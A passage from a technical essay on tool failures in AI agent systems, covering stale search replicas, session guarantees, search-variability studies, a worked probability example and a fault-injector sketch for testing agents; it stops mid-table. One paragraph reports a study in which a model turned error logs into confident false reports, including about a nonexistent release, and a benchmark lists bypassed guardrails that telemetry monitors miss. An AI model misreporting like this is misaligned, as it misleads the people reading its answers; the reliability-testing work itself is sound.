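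Whether a gray failure is also an inconsistent failure depends on whether the monitor is a user of the tool. Huang and colleagues treat the monitor as part of the system, which makes it a detecting mechanism that failed to raise a signal, so the application has an unsignaled failure. A monitor that sends its own requests from outside is another user, and if it gets correct service while the agent doesn't, the failure is inconsistent. A monitor that only reads the harness's log is reading a record of what the agent received, so it isn't a user of the tool.

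The gray failure scheme also has a gap that matters for agents. Huang and colleagues don't count a problem as a failure if neither the application nor the monitor notices it. That is reasonable for a network, where an application usually notices missing data, but it works badly for a plausible wrong price. The 2004 definitions count a wrong price as a failure even if nobody notices it, and the experiments on unsignaled failures suggest that many agents wouldn't notice it.

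### Why the same question gets different answers

The most common reason is probably the one in the running example, where the copies of the data, called replicas, update at different times. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) gives an example from web search. A search engine is too big for one machine, so many servers share the work, and the index changes constantly. At one time people could watch Google's results "dance" by sending the same query to `www.google.com`, `www2.google.com` and `www3.google.com`, which reached different data centers.

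Caches have a similar effect. One caller gets an answer stored an hour ago, and another, whose request reaches a machine with nothing stored, gets a new one.

Some services deliberately give different callers different answers. A search for "pharmacy" should return different shops in Oslo and Lima, and a shopping site may rank products by each customer's past purchases. An agent that runs in a distant data center may get results for the data center's location instead of its user's. In that case the tool's answer is correct for the caller's apparent location, and the failure is in the harness, which didn't pass on the user's location.

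A service may also return a sample of the matching items, and that sample can change between requests even if the underlying data stays the same.

Callers can get different answers even when nothing is faulty. Lamport and colleagues point out that if two processors read a working clock just as it advances, one may get the old time and the other the new one.

### Eventual consistency and session guarantees

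Database engineers have terms for the disagreements they allow between replicas, and these terms are also useful for tools. A replicated service is eventually consistent if all its copies would become identical once updates stopped. This requires every update to reach every copy eventually, and all copies to apply conflicting updates in the same order.

Eventual consistency sets no time limit for a service's copies of the data to match. If the service never stops receiving updates, the copies may never all match, so an outside caller can't show that the service has broken its promise. A promise of eventual consistency alone is therefore of little use to an agent that needs an answer now.

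Session guarantees are stronger, but they apply to only one caller at a time. A session is the series of reads and writes that one application performs.

- **Monotonic reads:** once a read has reflected an update, later reads in the same session must reflect it too. Results never go backward.
- **Read your writes:** reads in a session reflect the updates that the session itself made earlier.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address and reads the record back to check. Without a read-your-writes guarantee, the second request may reach a copy that lacks the change, and the agent sees the old address. This delayed visibility caused trouble for the checking wrapper in the experiment by Mansoor and colleagues. Even with the guarantee, the agent may not see the address it wrote, because someone else may have changed it in the meantime.

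A system can keep these guarantees by tracking which updates a session has seen and reading only from copies that have them. If it can't reach such a copy, it should tell the caller that it can't keep the guarantee, because an error is easier for the agent to notice than old data.

According to *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees*, a service can always provide monotonic reads, even when its servers can't reach one another, by returning only updates that have already reached every server. It can't always provide the read-your-writes guarantee under those conditions, because if an agent writes to one server and then loses its connection to it, the other servers may not have the update and can't get it.

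Monotonic reads prevents a search API from returning version 4.1 and then 4.0 within one session, but it allows the API to return 4.0 forever. Returning only updates that have reached every copy makes staleness worse, because one slow copy then delays updates for everyone.

The monotonic reads guarantee also applies only to reads by the same process, according to Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads*, a reference page by a group that tests databases. If two sub-agents have separate sessions, one may keep getting 4.1 and the other 4.0 without violating the guarantee. The database terms therefore separate the same two situations as the 2004 definition of a user, namely one caller whose answers change and several callers who get different answers.

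### When a disagreement is permitted

A shop's stock tool might promise figures no more than ten minutes old. If someone bought a lamp five minutes ago, "12 lamps" and "11 lamps" can both be correct. If one copy of the stock data hasn't updated since yesterday, an answer from it is a failure even if it matches the others.

Sometimes a tool's job includes giving every caller the same answer. Suppose two sub-agents prepare the two halves of an invoice, and each asks a currency tool for the exchange rate. The rate moves slightly between their calls. Each answer was correct when it arrived, but the two halves use different rates, and the totals don't match. The tool failed only if someone expected it to give one rate for the whole invoice. If its documentation says that rates change every few seconds, the lead agent should have fetched the rate once and passed it to both sub-agents.

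Ranked search results are the hardest case, because there is usually no single correct list. A test that counts every difference as a failure will report far too many failures. A better test would use questions with known answers and check whether each caller gets the right one.

### YouTube searches over twelve weeks

Researchers often use YouTube's search API to collect data. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, tested whether the same search returns the same videos when repeated. The searches covered six subjects, such as the Brexit referendum and the discovery of the Higgs boson, each over the 28 days around a key date. To stay under the API's limit on results, Efstratiou sent a separate query for each subject and hour, or 4,032 queries per round. Efstratiou ran 16 rounds between February and April 2025, normally five days apart.

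The study compared rounds using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of videos in both sets divided by the number in either. Identical sets score 1. By the end, similarity to the first round had fallen to about 0.3 for some subjects, so two sets of equal size would share about 46% of their videos.

The number of videos hardly changed. The Brexit searches returned about 560 per round, with a standard deviation of 22, so a monitor that counted results would have reported no problem.

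Replicas that update at different times are an unlikely explanation, because all the videos were at least eleven months old when the first round began, and any reasonable system would have copied them everywhere by then. Deleted videos can't explain the result, because later rounds also returned videos that earlier ones had left out. The page limit didn't cut off results, since a page holds 50 videos and no hour returned more than 31.

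Efstratiou suggests that the API returns a sample that depends on how much interest a subject attracted at the time. Results for the Higgs boson were far more stable than those for the other subjects, and the API reported a much smaller pool of matching videos for it, about 40,000 on average compared with nearly a million for the World Cup. Smaller pools may give more stable results, but six subjects aren't enough to establish this.

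Requests that named a specific video or comment thread were stable. For videos that appeared in both the first and last rounds, the sets of comments had similarities between 0.976 and 0.999. An agent that expects to need the same videos again should therefore save their identifiers instead of repeating the search. This also uses less of the daily quota, since a search takes 100 units and a request by identifier typically takes one. A new account gets 10,000 units a day, enough for only 100 searches.

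One researcher repeated the queries over time, so the design shows how the service changed for one user. It doesn't show whether two users searching at the same moment would have received different videos. Treating each call as a separate observer wouldn't quite fix this, because the rounds were days apart. Whether the changes are a failure depends on what the search is for. Someone looking for a video to watch can do without a complete list, but a researcher who needs every matching video got a partial list with no warning.

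### Google searches a moment apart and a week apart

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, came closer to testing simultaneous callers. DR Tulu is an open model that searches the web and writes long reports, and the team wanted to know how much its tools contribute to differences between runs. They sent each of 100 search queries to Google twice, with the two calls close together in one test and a week apart in the other, and compared the snippets, the short extracts that appear with each result.

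| Results compared | Shared, calls close together | Shared, a week apart | Same rank, calls close together | Same rank, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.34 | 3.48 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 6.01 | 5.64 | 2.93 |

On average, two calls made at almost the same time shared 7.67 of their top ten results, with only 5.64 at the same rank. Calls a week apart shared 6.01. About 2.3 results therefore differed almost at once and about 4.0 after a week, so more than half of the difference after a week may be unrelated to the passage of time. Without the near-simultaneous calls as a baseline, a tester would have attributed all of it to changes in the web or the index.

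The calls made close together are good evidence of how results differ between parallel sub-agents that send the same query, assuming the sub-agents share an account and location, as the test calls presumably did. They also show how much one agent's results may change if it immediately repeats a search. They don't show how results differ between separate users, whose locations and histories might add further differences. The calls a week apart, like the YouTube rounds, show how one user's service changes over time.

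None of these numbers is a failure rate, because the team didn't check whether any result was wrong. In their printed example, two searches for the writer and spy E. Howard Hunt both put his Wikipedia page first. Amazon's page about him appears in both lists, but at different ranks and under different web addresses, so a comparison by address would count it as two different results. This disagreement looks harmless, since a reader would learn much the same from either result. But for a question such as which release of a library is newest, a change in the top result could change the answer. The top result differed for about 12 of the 100 queries even when the calls were close together.

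### Separating the tool's variation from the agent's

If an agent answers the same question differently in two runs, the tool may have returned different results, or the model may have searched for something else or read the same results differently. An outside tester usually can't inspect a hosted search engine's index or update schedule, so the only way to separate these causes is to hold some of them constant.

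Shao and colleagues measured the tool with fixed queries, so the model had no influence on what was searched. To measure the agent, they ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same questions with their search pipeline. On 300 short questions, the two runs gave different final answers 29.3% of the time. They attribute this to the model, since small differences early in a long run can grow. But the pipeline searches the web during each run, so unless it reused stored results, the 29.3% also includes differences from the search engine.

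They also had GPT-4.1 score the same runs twice to see whether the judge added variation. On the short questions the scores were 67.67 and 66.33, and on two sets of longer tasks they differed by less than 0.3 points. These are averages, so changes in individual verdicts may have cancelled out.

Reddit Answers finds posts on the discussion site Reddit and writes a summary of them. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted the same set of 10,000 queries to it three times in a row. They found that most of the differences between runs came from which posts the system retrieved. An agent that used Reddit Answers as a tool would receive only the finished summary, so it couldn't tell whether two summaries differed because of the posts or the wording.

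The three passes ran back to back, but each covered 10,000 queries, so some time must have passed between repeats of the same query. Like the YouTube study, this one mostly shows how a service varies for one caller. It also supports treating a single run as weak evidence about a live search tool.

Repeating runs and averaging the scores is a simpler way to deal with the variation. For a test on rare genetic diseases, Shao and colleagues averaged ten runs of their own model and three runs of the more expensive commercial systems. This gives a more reliable score for the agent and the search tool together, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from each. Other work, such as ChurnBench and *RITE*, uses controlled or recorded data instead of live search. Differences between models then can't come from changes in a search engine, but the tests also can't show how a real search engine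 behaves.

A tester could measure both sources of variation on the same task by saving the search results from one run and having the model answer from them several times. The variation in those answers comes from the model. The tester could then send the same queries to the live search engine again to see how much its results vary.

A consistent failure is easier to find in averages than an inconsistent one. While training DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues ran out of credits for their search service a few times. Tool errors rose, the model made more calls as it retried, and its average reward fell until the team refilled the account. If one copy of the search index had instead returned old pages to one call in ten, it would have affected only some runs at any moment, and the change in average reward might have looked like ordinary noise.

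## A search API that returns different stale answers, step by step

Suppose an agent calls `search` to find the current version of a software library, and the API runs on five copies of its index. Version 4.2 came out this morning and version 4.1 came out four days ago. The figures for this API are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Copies | Last refresh | Answer | Chance per call |
|---|---|---|---|
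| 2 | This morning, after the release | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A day ago | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | A week ago | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Each call goes to one copy at random, independently of earlier calls. Every reply arrives within a second, in the right format, without a date, and with `isError` set to false. The pair of replies described earlier, 4.1 followed by 4.0, would occur in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of paired calls.

Real search services behave somewhat like this. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, found that different data centers of the same search service can return different results for the same query, probably because their indexes are not synchronized.

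The ages in the table are plausible too. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested four vendors' search APIs on public values that change every few seconds or minutes, repeating the questions every 45 minutes for about three days. For most of these values, the typical answer was almost current from Google, about an hour old from OpenAI, eight hours old from xAI and eleven hours old from Anthropic.

### Classifying it on each axis

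Whether the API has failed depends on what it should return. If it should return the release that is current at the moment of the call, 4.1 and 4.0 are both wrong and 60% of calls fail. The operator can object that every index lags behind the web and that nobody promised otherwise. If the documentation had promised results no more than two days old, 4.1 would be acceptable, and only the one call in five that returns 4.0 would fail. But the documentation doesn't mention freshness, which is a specification fault, and the question asked for the current version. The stricter reading therefore seems fair, and the calculations below use it.

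The failure also depends on the library having a new release. If its maintainers had released nothing for a month, all five copies would return the same correct answer, even though one had stopped refreshing. That copy would contain an error that had not yet caused a failure.

On the domain axis this is a content failure, because the reply comes promptly but gives the wrong version number. Version 4.0 was correct a week ago, but the delay was in updating the copy, not in replying to the agent.

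The failure is unsignaled because neither the reply nor the error flag contains a warning. A line in the API's documentation saying "results may be out of date" wouldn't count as a signal. It would apply equally to all five copies, including the two that are right, so it can't be the result of a check on the answer delivered. The API could run such a check, since each copy has the time of its last refresh, but it doesn't.

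The failure is inconsistent if at least two observers use the API. When two people's agents query it at the same moment, they get different answers with probability 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64, and some agents get correct service.

The failures count as inconsistent because the agents call a single API and can't choose a copy, and Avižienis and colleagues define service by what its users perceive. An engineer who logs in to the machines could reasonably call the failures consistent, since each copy fails in the same way for everyone who reaches it. One copy always returns 4.0 and two always return 4.1. The engineer's description would be the better one if the operator published a separate address for each copy.

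### Changing one feature at a time

| Change | Domain | Detectability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Content | Unsignaled | Inconsistent |
| All five copies are a day old | Content | Unsignaled | Consistent |
| Outdated replies carry a "cached results" notice | Content | Signaled | Inconsistent |
| The week-old copy hangs | Content for 4.1, silence for the hung calls | Unsignaled, but a time limit catches the hung calls | Inconsistent |
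| Only one agent calls, three times in sequence | Content | Unsignaled | Doesn't apply, strictly |
| Three sub-agents call in parallel | Content | Unsignaled | Inconsistent |

**Suppose all copies are a day old.** Every caller now gets 4.1, however often it repeats the call. Avižienis and colleagues list consistent failures among the controlled kinds that designers aim for, but a consistent failure is worse for an agent that checks a tool by asking again. It is easier for the operator to detect, though. A monitor that sends one search with a known answer will always find the problem, whereas with the original mix of copies it would get 4.2 and report a healthy service 40% of the time.

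If the API attaches a "cached results" notice only to outdated replies, the failure is signaled, and the agent can keep calling until it gets a reply without the notice. That takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 calls on average. But an API that answers only from an index might reasonably attach the notice to every reply. Then 40% of the notices would accompany a correct answer, and the notice would describe how the API produced the reply, not whether anything had gone wrong. It should not count as a signal in that case, for the same reason that the sentence in the documentation doesn't.

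Suppose the week-old copy stops replying instead of returning 4.0, so the API answers only four calls in five. If the harness times out after 30 seconds and tries again, the replies it eventually receives are 4.2 and 4.1 in equal numbers. The chance that a reply is right therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but each reply takes an average of 7.5 seconds longer. The failure is also noticeable, since the chance of at least one hang in three calls is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

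If one agent makes three calls in sequence, the API has a single user, who may get different answers over time. On two successive calls, the second answer is older than the first with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. The agent has both answers in its context and could notice. If three sub-agents make one call each in parallel, the failure is inconsistent in the full sense, because different users can get different answers. Each sub-agent sees only one answer, so no agent notices the difference unless they report the version number to the lead agent.

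Which of these happens may depend on the product. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time. When the researchers used the vendors' APIs, only the OpenAI model sent parallel queries. They think the instructions in the harness probably explain the difference. Agents that search in sequence also take words for the next query from earlier results, so their successive calls rarely repeat the same question.

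### What three independent calls reveal

Let *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2 be the chances that a call returns 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. If the calls are independent, all three agree with probability

*a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 0.064 + 0.064 + 0.008 = 0.136

They disagree in the other 0.864 of cases, so three calls are quite good at exposing the failure. They are much worse at finding the right answer. The table lists every combination, in any order:

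| Replies | Probability | Majority | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | *a*³ = 0.064 | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| 4.2, 4.2, 4.1 | 3*a*²*b* = 0.192 | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| 4.2, 4.2, 4.0 | 3*a*²*c* = 0.096 | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| 4.2, 4.1, 4.1 | 3*ab*² = 0.192 | 4.1 | **4.2** |
| 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 | 6*abc* = 0.192 | None | **4.2** |
| 4.2, 4.0, 4.0 | 3*ac*² = 0.048 | 4.0 | **4.2** |
| 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | *b*³ = 0.064 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
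| 4.1, 4.1, 4.0 | 3*b*²*c* = 0.096 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 3*bc*² = 0.048 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | *c*³ = 0.008 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The "Majority" column shows the result of a vote among the three replies. The vote picks the current version with probability *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*) = 0.352, picks a stale version with probability 0.456, and has no majority with probability 0.192. A single call is right with probability 0.40, so voting does slightly worse than not checking. If the agent picks one of the three replies at random when there is no majority, its probability of being right rises to 0.352 + 0.192/3 = 0.416, which is hardly worth two extra calls.

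More votes don't help. With five calls, the chance that at least three return 4.2 falls to 0.317. Voting works when most sources are right and the wrong ones give different answers, but here most of the copies are out of date and two of them have the same wrong answer.

Even when all three replies match, an agent that trusted them would be right in only 0.064/0.136 = 47% of cases.

### Why a date helps

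If each reply carries the time at which its copy was last refreshed, the agent can take the newest. That is right whenever at least one of the three calls reached a current copy:

1 − (1 − *a*)³ = 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

The agent can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, but it needs the dates to know which answer to prefer. In the remaining 0.216 of cases, all three replies are stale, but the agent can see from the dates that even the newest is a day old and can look elsewhere. Six dated calls would be enough for a 95% chance of getting the current version.

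A date is useful even with one call. The agent could reject any result more than six hours old and call again until it got a newer one. In the variant where all five copies are a day old, repeated calls return the same answer, so the agent can detect the problem only from the date.

Version numbers have an order, so the agent could take the highest one returned. For this question that usually works, and it gives the same 0.784. It fails if the maintainers withdraw 4.2 because of a bug, since an old copy will still list it. Most facts have no such order. If three calls return hotel prices of $140, $155 and $148, the agent can't tell from the numbers which is current.

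Databases that keep several copies of their data use the same method. They read from some of the copies, compare the versions and return the newest. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, give the probability that a read misses the latest version altogether. If *W* of *N* copies have it and the database reads *R* different copies at random, the probability is

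C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With five copies, two of them current, and three reads, this is C(3, 3)/C(5, 3) = 1/10. Taking the newest would be right 90% of the time instead of 78.4%, because no read is wasted on a copy already seen. The three replies would also never all agree, since no version is on three copies. With four reads, success is certain. A public search API rarely lets its callers pick copies, so the lower figure is the realistic one.

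The NIST beacon is a public endpoint whose value changes every minute. When *Fetch, Read, Reuse* asked Anthropic's API about it, most answers came from a copy more than ten days old, and nearly all the rest were either current or refusals. This is much like the example with the middle group of copies removed. The paper could tell old answers from current ones because Anthropic's API reports when it retrieved each page. The other three services reported no retrieval time in its tests. The paper also found that outside observers had great difficulty telling a stale answer about an ordinary web page from one that was simply wrong.

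It seems safer for the harness to compare the dates itself and give the model only the newest reply than to pass along all the dated replies. *StaleBench* (2026) tested agents' memories, where an old and a new statement of the same fact match a question about equally well. Plain retrieval returned the old statement 53% of the time. Sorting by timestamp put the new statement first but kept the old one, and one of the two models given this text answered worse than it had with plain retrieval.

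### When the calls aren't independent

These figures assume that each call picks a copy independently of earlier calls, but many services use sticky routing, which keeps sending the same caller to the same copy. Operators have a good reason to do this because, as Bailis and colleagues note, a caller who stays with one copy never gets older data after newer data.

With sticky routing, an agent that reached the week-old copy gets 4.0 three times. The failure looks consistent to that agent, although another user's agent may be getting 4.2. If all three calls go to one copy in a share *s* of cases and are independent in the rest, the three replies agree with probability *s* + 0.136(1 − *s*), and the newest reply is current with probability 0.4*s* + 0.784(1 − *s*).

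| Share of cases with sticky calls | All three agree | A unanimous answer is current | The newest reply is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 0.47 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.41 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the bottom row, three calls give exactly as much information as one. The agent usually doesn't know which row it is in.

A cache keyed on the query affects the agent the same way but is classified differently. It stores the first reply to "current version of library X" and returns it when the same query comes in again. If all users share the cache, they all get the same wrong answer until it expires, so the failure is actually consistent.

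Using a second account may not avoid this. In every completed trial in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another, even when the two customers called from different countries. Some harnesses also add their own cache, including the tool library that Shao and colleagues built for DR Tulu and any system that adopts the proposal in *ToolCaching*.

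Rewording the query can also fail to get a fresh answer, because some caches match on meaning. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a cache that turns each query into a list of numbers and reuses a stored answer from the same session if the two lists have a similarity of at least 0.90. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so they get the same answer. The cache keeps answers for five minutes. *Cortex* (2025) also matches on meaning, and uses a model to score each stored result from 1 to 10 for how long it is likely to stay valid. The answer to a question about a current version should get a low score, if the model scores it correctly.

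Fetching a known page is easier to repeat independently than a search. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that adding a random tag to the end of a web address made all three of these services fetch the page again. A search query can't safely be changed this way, because an extra word may change the results.

An earlier call can also affect the results of a later one. Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, from an address in Boston. The second search returned the chain's Hawaii stores as well as the Boston one. Google may work differently now, but the example shows why a repeated call within one session may not be an independent check on the first.

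Repeated identical answers should sometimes arouse suspicion. One value in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* came from crates.io, the Rust package registry, and rose about every two minutes. OpenAI's API returned the same number for many rounds in a row, and its most outdated answers were about 40 hours old. Anyone who knew how fast the value should rise could have recognized the answers as stale without a date.

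### What false alarms cost

Search results also differ between calls when nothing is wrong. Services update their indexes, tailor results to the caller's location and run experiments on their users. Hannák and colleagues attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalization, after controlling for other causes.

An agent that compared whole lists of results would therefore raise alarms often. Goyal and colleagues ran each of their Reddit Answers queries three times, and only 27.2% of those for large communities returned the same sources every time, so comparing lists would have flagged the other 72.8%. Comparing the written summaries would be no better. For smaller communities, when two summaries had different sources, they were nearly identical in only 0.01% of pairs.

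The comparison should cover only the fact in question. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a test in which the same query to a commercial search API can return different snippets, rankings and websites on different days, but the correct answers don't change because the questions are about stable facts. For the library, the harness would extract the version number from each reply, treat "v4.2" and "4.2.0" as equal, and ignore everything else. A reply without a version number would count as no answer.

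Extraction also makes mistakes. Suppose it misreads 2% of replies, and an agent handles 1,000 such questions a day, of which 10 run into the five-copy problem and the rest reach a healthy service.

- **Real alarms:** three calls per question expose the problem in 0.864 × 10, or about 9 cases.
- **False alarms, comparing version numbers:** at least one misreading occurs in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of the healthy cases, or about 58.
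- **False alarms, comparing lists:** at the rate for Reddit Answers, about 720.

Even the better method gives more than six false alarms for each real one, though a second look at the replies would clear up most misreadings with little extra work. *ToolCaching* puts the price of search at about $5 per thousand calls, so 2,000 extra searches a day would cost about $10, and the harness can send them in parallel.

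Some false alarms remain even with perfect extraction. If a release comes out between the first call and the second, the two answers will differ even though each was correct when it arrived. Bailis and colleagues describe the same problem for a database that detects stale replies by comparing copies.

If the function the builder wrote down at the start allows results up to two days old, then 4.1 is correct service, and a disagreement between 4.2 and 4.1 is a false alarm. Three independent calls return a mix of 4.2 and 4.1, with no 4.0, in 0.8³ − 0.4³ − 0.4³ = 0.384 of cases. If replies included dates, the harness could ignore those differences and report only the copy that is a week behind.

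## Using the three axes together to design fault tests

An agent that copes with stale answers from the search API might still handle a slow tool or an error message badly, so a tester needs to test other faults too. Each of the three axes has two values, which gives eight combinations.

### The eight combinations and halts

| Domain | Signal | Consistency | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
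| Content | Signaled | Consistent | A map tool's access key has expired, and every caller gets an error | Stop and report, or use another tool |
| Content | Signaled | Inconsistent | One of three copies of a stock tool has lost its database and returns errors | Retry, since the next call may reach a working copy |
| Content | Unsignaled | Consistent | A currency tool gives every caller 10.8 dollars to the euro | Cross-check with a different source |
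| Content | Unsignaled | Inconsistent | A search API gives one caller version 4.2 and another 4.0 | Cross-check, and compare dates if there are any |
| Timing | Signaled | Consistent | A report tool sends every caller a notice that results will be ten minutes late | Wait |
| Timing | Signaled | Inconsistent | One copy of the report tool is overloaded, and only its callers get the notice | Wait, or try again if a faster copy may answer |
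| Timing | Unsignaled | Consistent | A payment tool takes 40 seconds for everyone, and the harness waits only 30 | Check whether the payment went through before retrying |
| Timing | Unsignaled | Inconsistent | One copy of the payment tool is slow, so one sub-agent's call times out and another's doesn't | Check whether the payment went through before retrying |
| Halt | Either | Either | A booking tool receives a request and never replies | Stop waiting at the time limit, check for the booking, then retry once or report |

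The responses are starting points. Suresh Babu and Agrawal built a similar mapping into their software, which repeats a call that timed out, fetches new data when its context is stale, and cross-checks sources that conflict. When each method could make only one recovery attempt, their software completed 94.0% of simulated tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retrying.

Unsignaled timing failures are the most likely combination to change class, because the harness sends the model a timeout error when its time limit runs out. The failure is then unsignaled between the tool and the harness but signaled between the harness and the model. The time limit doesn't catch responses that arrive too early.

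Signaled timing failures are rare because the tool has to detect that it is running late and send a message before it has a result. MCP's progress messages make this possible.

The consistency axis needs at least two observers, so a test with one agent can cover only the four combinations of domain and signal.

### Where published fault lists fall

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults into simulated scheduling, travel, customer-support and shopping tasks. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested software that decides whether to allow each tool call. The tests replayed recorded sequences of calls, without a language model, and injected faults from a catalog of six types.

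The table below compares these two lists with four from studies described earlier, including AgentChaosBench, the telemetry benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Telemetry is a system's record of its own operation, such as which calls it made and how long they took. A timeout is in the "signaled" column if the agent received it as an error message.

| List | Signaled content | Unsignaled content | Late or silent | Hard to place |
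|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Timeout, connection reset, rate limits | Partial response, schema drift, stale data, empty response | High latency | Cascading failure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool failure, timeout between agents | Corrupted output, call sent to the wrong tool | Slow tool, slow delegation | Infinite loop, delegation to the wrong agent, oversized response, bypassed guardrail |
| Sigdel and Baral | Transient error, rate limit, partial write | Corrupt output | Timeout | Non-determinism |
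| Iannillo and colleagues | Explicit error | Minor mistake, incorrect output, invalid output | Delayed response, silent drop | None |
| Kraishan | Timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter | Wrong value | None | None |
| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | Timeout, unavailable tool | Malformed output, schema drift, partial response, stale context, plausible wrong output | None | Contradictory evidence |

None of the lists clearly includes a signaled timing failure, although a rate-limit refusal that gives a waiting time comes close. The names can also mislead because the lists use them differently. In Kraishan's experiment, "schema drift" means an error message rejecting an argument, but Gupta lists it as a data fault alongside partial and stale responses.

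*ReliabilityBench* also ties the signal to whether a retry can succeed. According to its published algorithm, a fault that a retry can fix returns an error message, and any other fault returns a modified version of the tool's real reply. A tester who follows it can't inject a permanent failure with an accurate error message or a wrong value that disappears on the second call, though agents encounter both in practice.

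Gupta concluded that rate limits did the most harm, but the evidence is weak because few episodes failed. Each fault type ran in 80 episodes, and I calculate from the pass rates that 5 failed with rate limits, 3 with a mix of faults, 2 with partial responses and 1 with timeouts. Stale data is also rare in the mix. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls have a fault and 15% of those faults are stale data, so about 2.6% of calls return stale data.

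Zhang and colleagues used their faults to test diagnosis by giving language models the telemetry of 250 faulty runs and asking which of ten faults had occurred. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Models with up to 14 billion parameters were right in 13.6% to 19.2% of cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro in 24.8%. The benchmark defines several faults, such as corrupted output, by their difference from a fault-free run of the same task, so the record of the faulty run alone may contain no sign of them. Supplying the fault-free record raised the detection of oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points, but it didn't solve the detection of bypassed guardrails. A tester should record the correct value at the time of the fault, since it may be impossible to work out later.

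### Whether any list depends on the observer

None of the six lists defines a fault by what different observers receive. The closest is non-determinism in Sigdel and Baral's catalog, but it covers outputs that vary over repeated runs, not between callers. Their two published fault profiles also assign it no probability, so their 225 runs probably didn't include it.

In Suresh Babu and Agrawal's list, "contradictory evidence" means that tool outputs or retrieved documents conflict. A single program receives both sides and can compare them, but when a failure is inconsistent between two sub-agents, each may receive only one side.

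Gupta names "cache inconsistency" as the realistic source of stale data, and it often does give different callers different answers. But the test reproduces only the stale reply. The benchmark's "consistency" score measures whether the same agent succeeds every time it repeats a task, not whether different callers get the same answer.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system, defines one kind of failure by who can observe it. It calls this differential observability, the same mismatch between application and monitor as in gray failure. In four of the incidents, a model turned material such as error logs and old alerts into confident false reports, including one about a software release that didn't exist. A failure can therefore be signaled to the model but not to the person reading its answer. The study classifies past incidents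 and doesn't supply a fault to inject.

### An injector for the missing combinations

Iannillo and colleagues let a tester separately set the failure, how long it persists, and which calls it affects. An injector for inconsistent failures must also identify the caller. The injector sketched below sits between the agents and the tool.

```
calls = {}        # a separate count for each observer and tool

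function call(observer, tool, args):
    calls[observer, tool] += 1
    truth = run(tool, args)
    fault = plan.find(observer, tool, calls[observer, tool])

    value, delay, warning = truth, 0, none
    if fault:
        rng = random(seed, fault.group, tool, args)
        if fault.wrong_content:  value = alter(truth, rng)
        if fault.late:           delay = fault.delay     # may be "forever"
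        if fault.signaled:       warning = fault.text

    log(observer, tool, args, truth, value, delay, warning)
    if warning:  send(observer, warning)
    wait(delay)
    return value
```

The test plan lists which observers get a fault and on which of their calls. If all observers are in the same group, they receive the same wrong value and the failure is consistent. If they are in different groups, or some get no fault, it is inconsistent. A fault on only the first call is transient, and one on every call is permanent.

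The three `if` lines inside the fault block work independently, so a tester can test any domain with or without a warning. Turning on only the warning produces a false alarm, in which the tool works but reports a failure. In MCP, a warning about wrong content would be part of the reply, with `isError` set to true, and a warning about a delay would be a progress message. The tester should check that the harness shows the model both kinds of warning.

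The injector calculates each wrong value from the seed, the group, the tool and the arguments, so the same seed gives the same wrong values even if parallel sub-agents make their calls in a different order. Drawing the values in sequence from one random stream would be simpler, but the values could then change with the call order. The injector also needs data that doesn't change during the test, because otherwise two observers could get different correct answers.

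Because the tool always runs, an endless delay simulates a successful action whose reply was lost. Simulating a lost request would require another switch that skips the `run` line.

Kraishan ran an automatic check of the injector before collecting data. It confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault occurred exactly once and not too early, that altered values kept their type, and that the same inputs gave the same faults. With several observers, the check should also confirm that changing one observer's fault does not change the others' replies. Testers also have to discard runs in which the fault never occurred. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing-tool fault occurred in only 71% of its runs, although the chosen tool was always part of a known solution.

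### A test case with two sub-agents

The conference trip from the discussion of sub-agents can serve as a test. The hotel and flight sub-agents both ask an events tool for the dates, which are really June 3 to 5. A second tool, which fetches the conference's own web page, always works. The tester runs four versions ten times each:

| Version | Dates the hotel sub-agent receives | Dates the flight sub-agent receives |
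|---|---|---|
| Clean | June 3–5 | June 3–5 |
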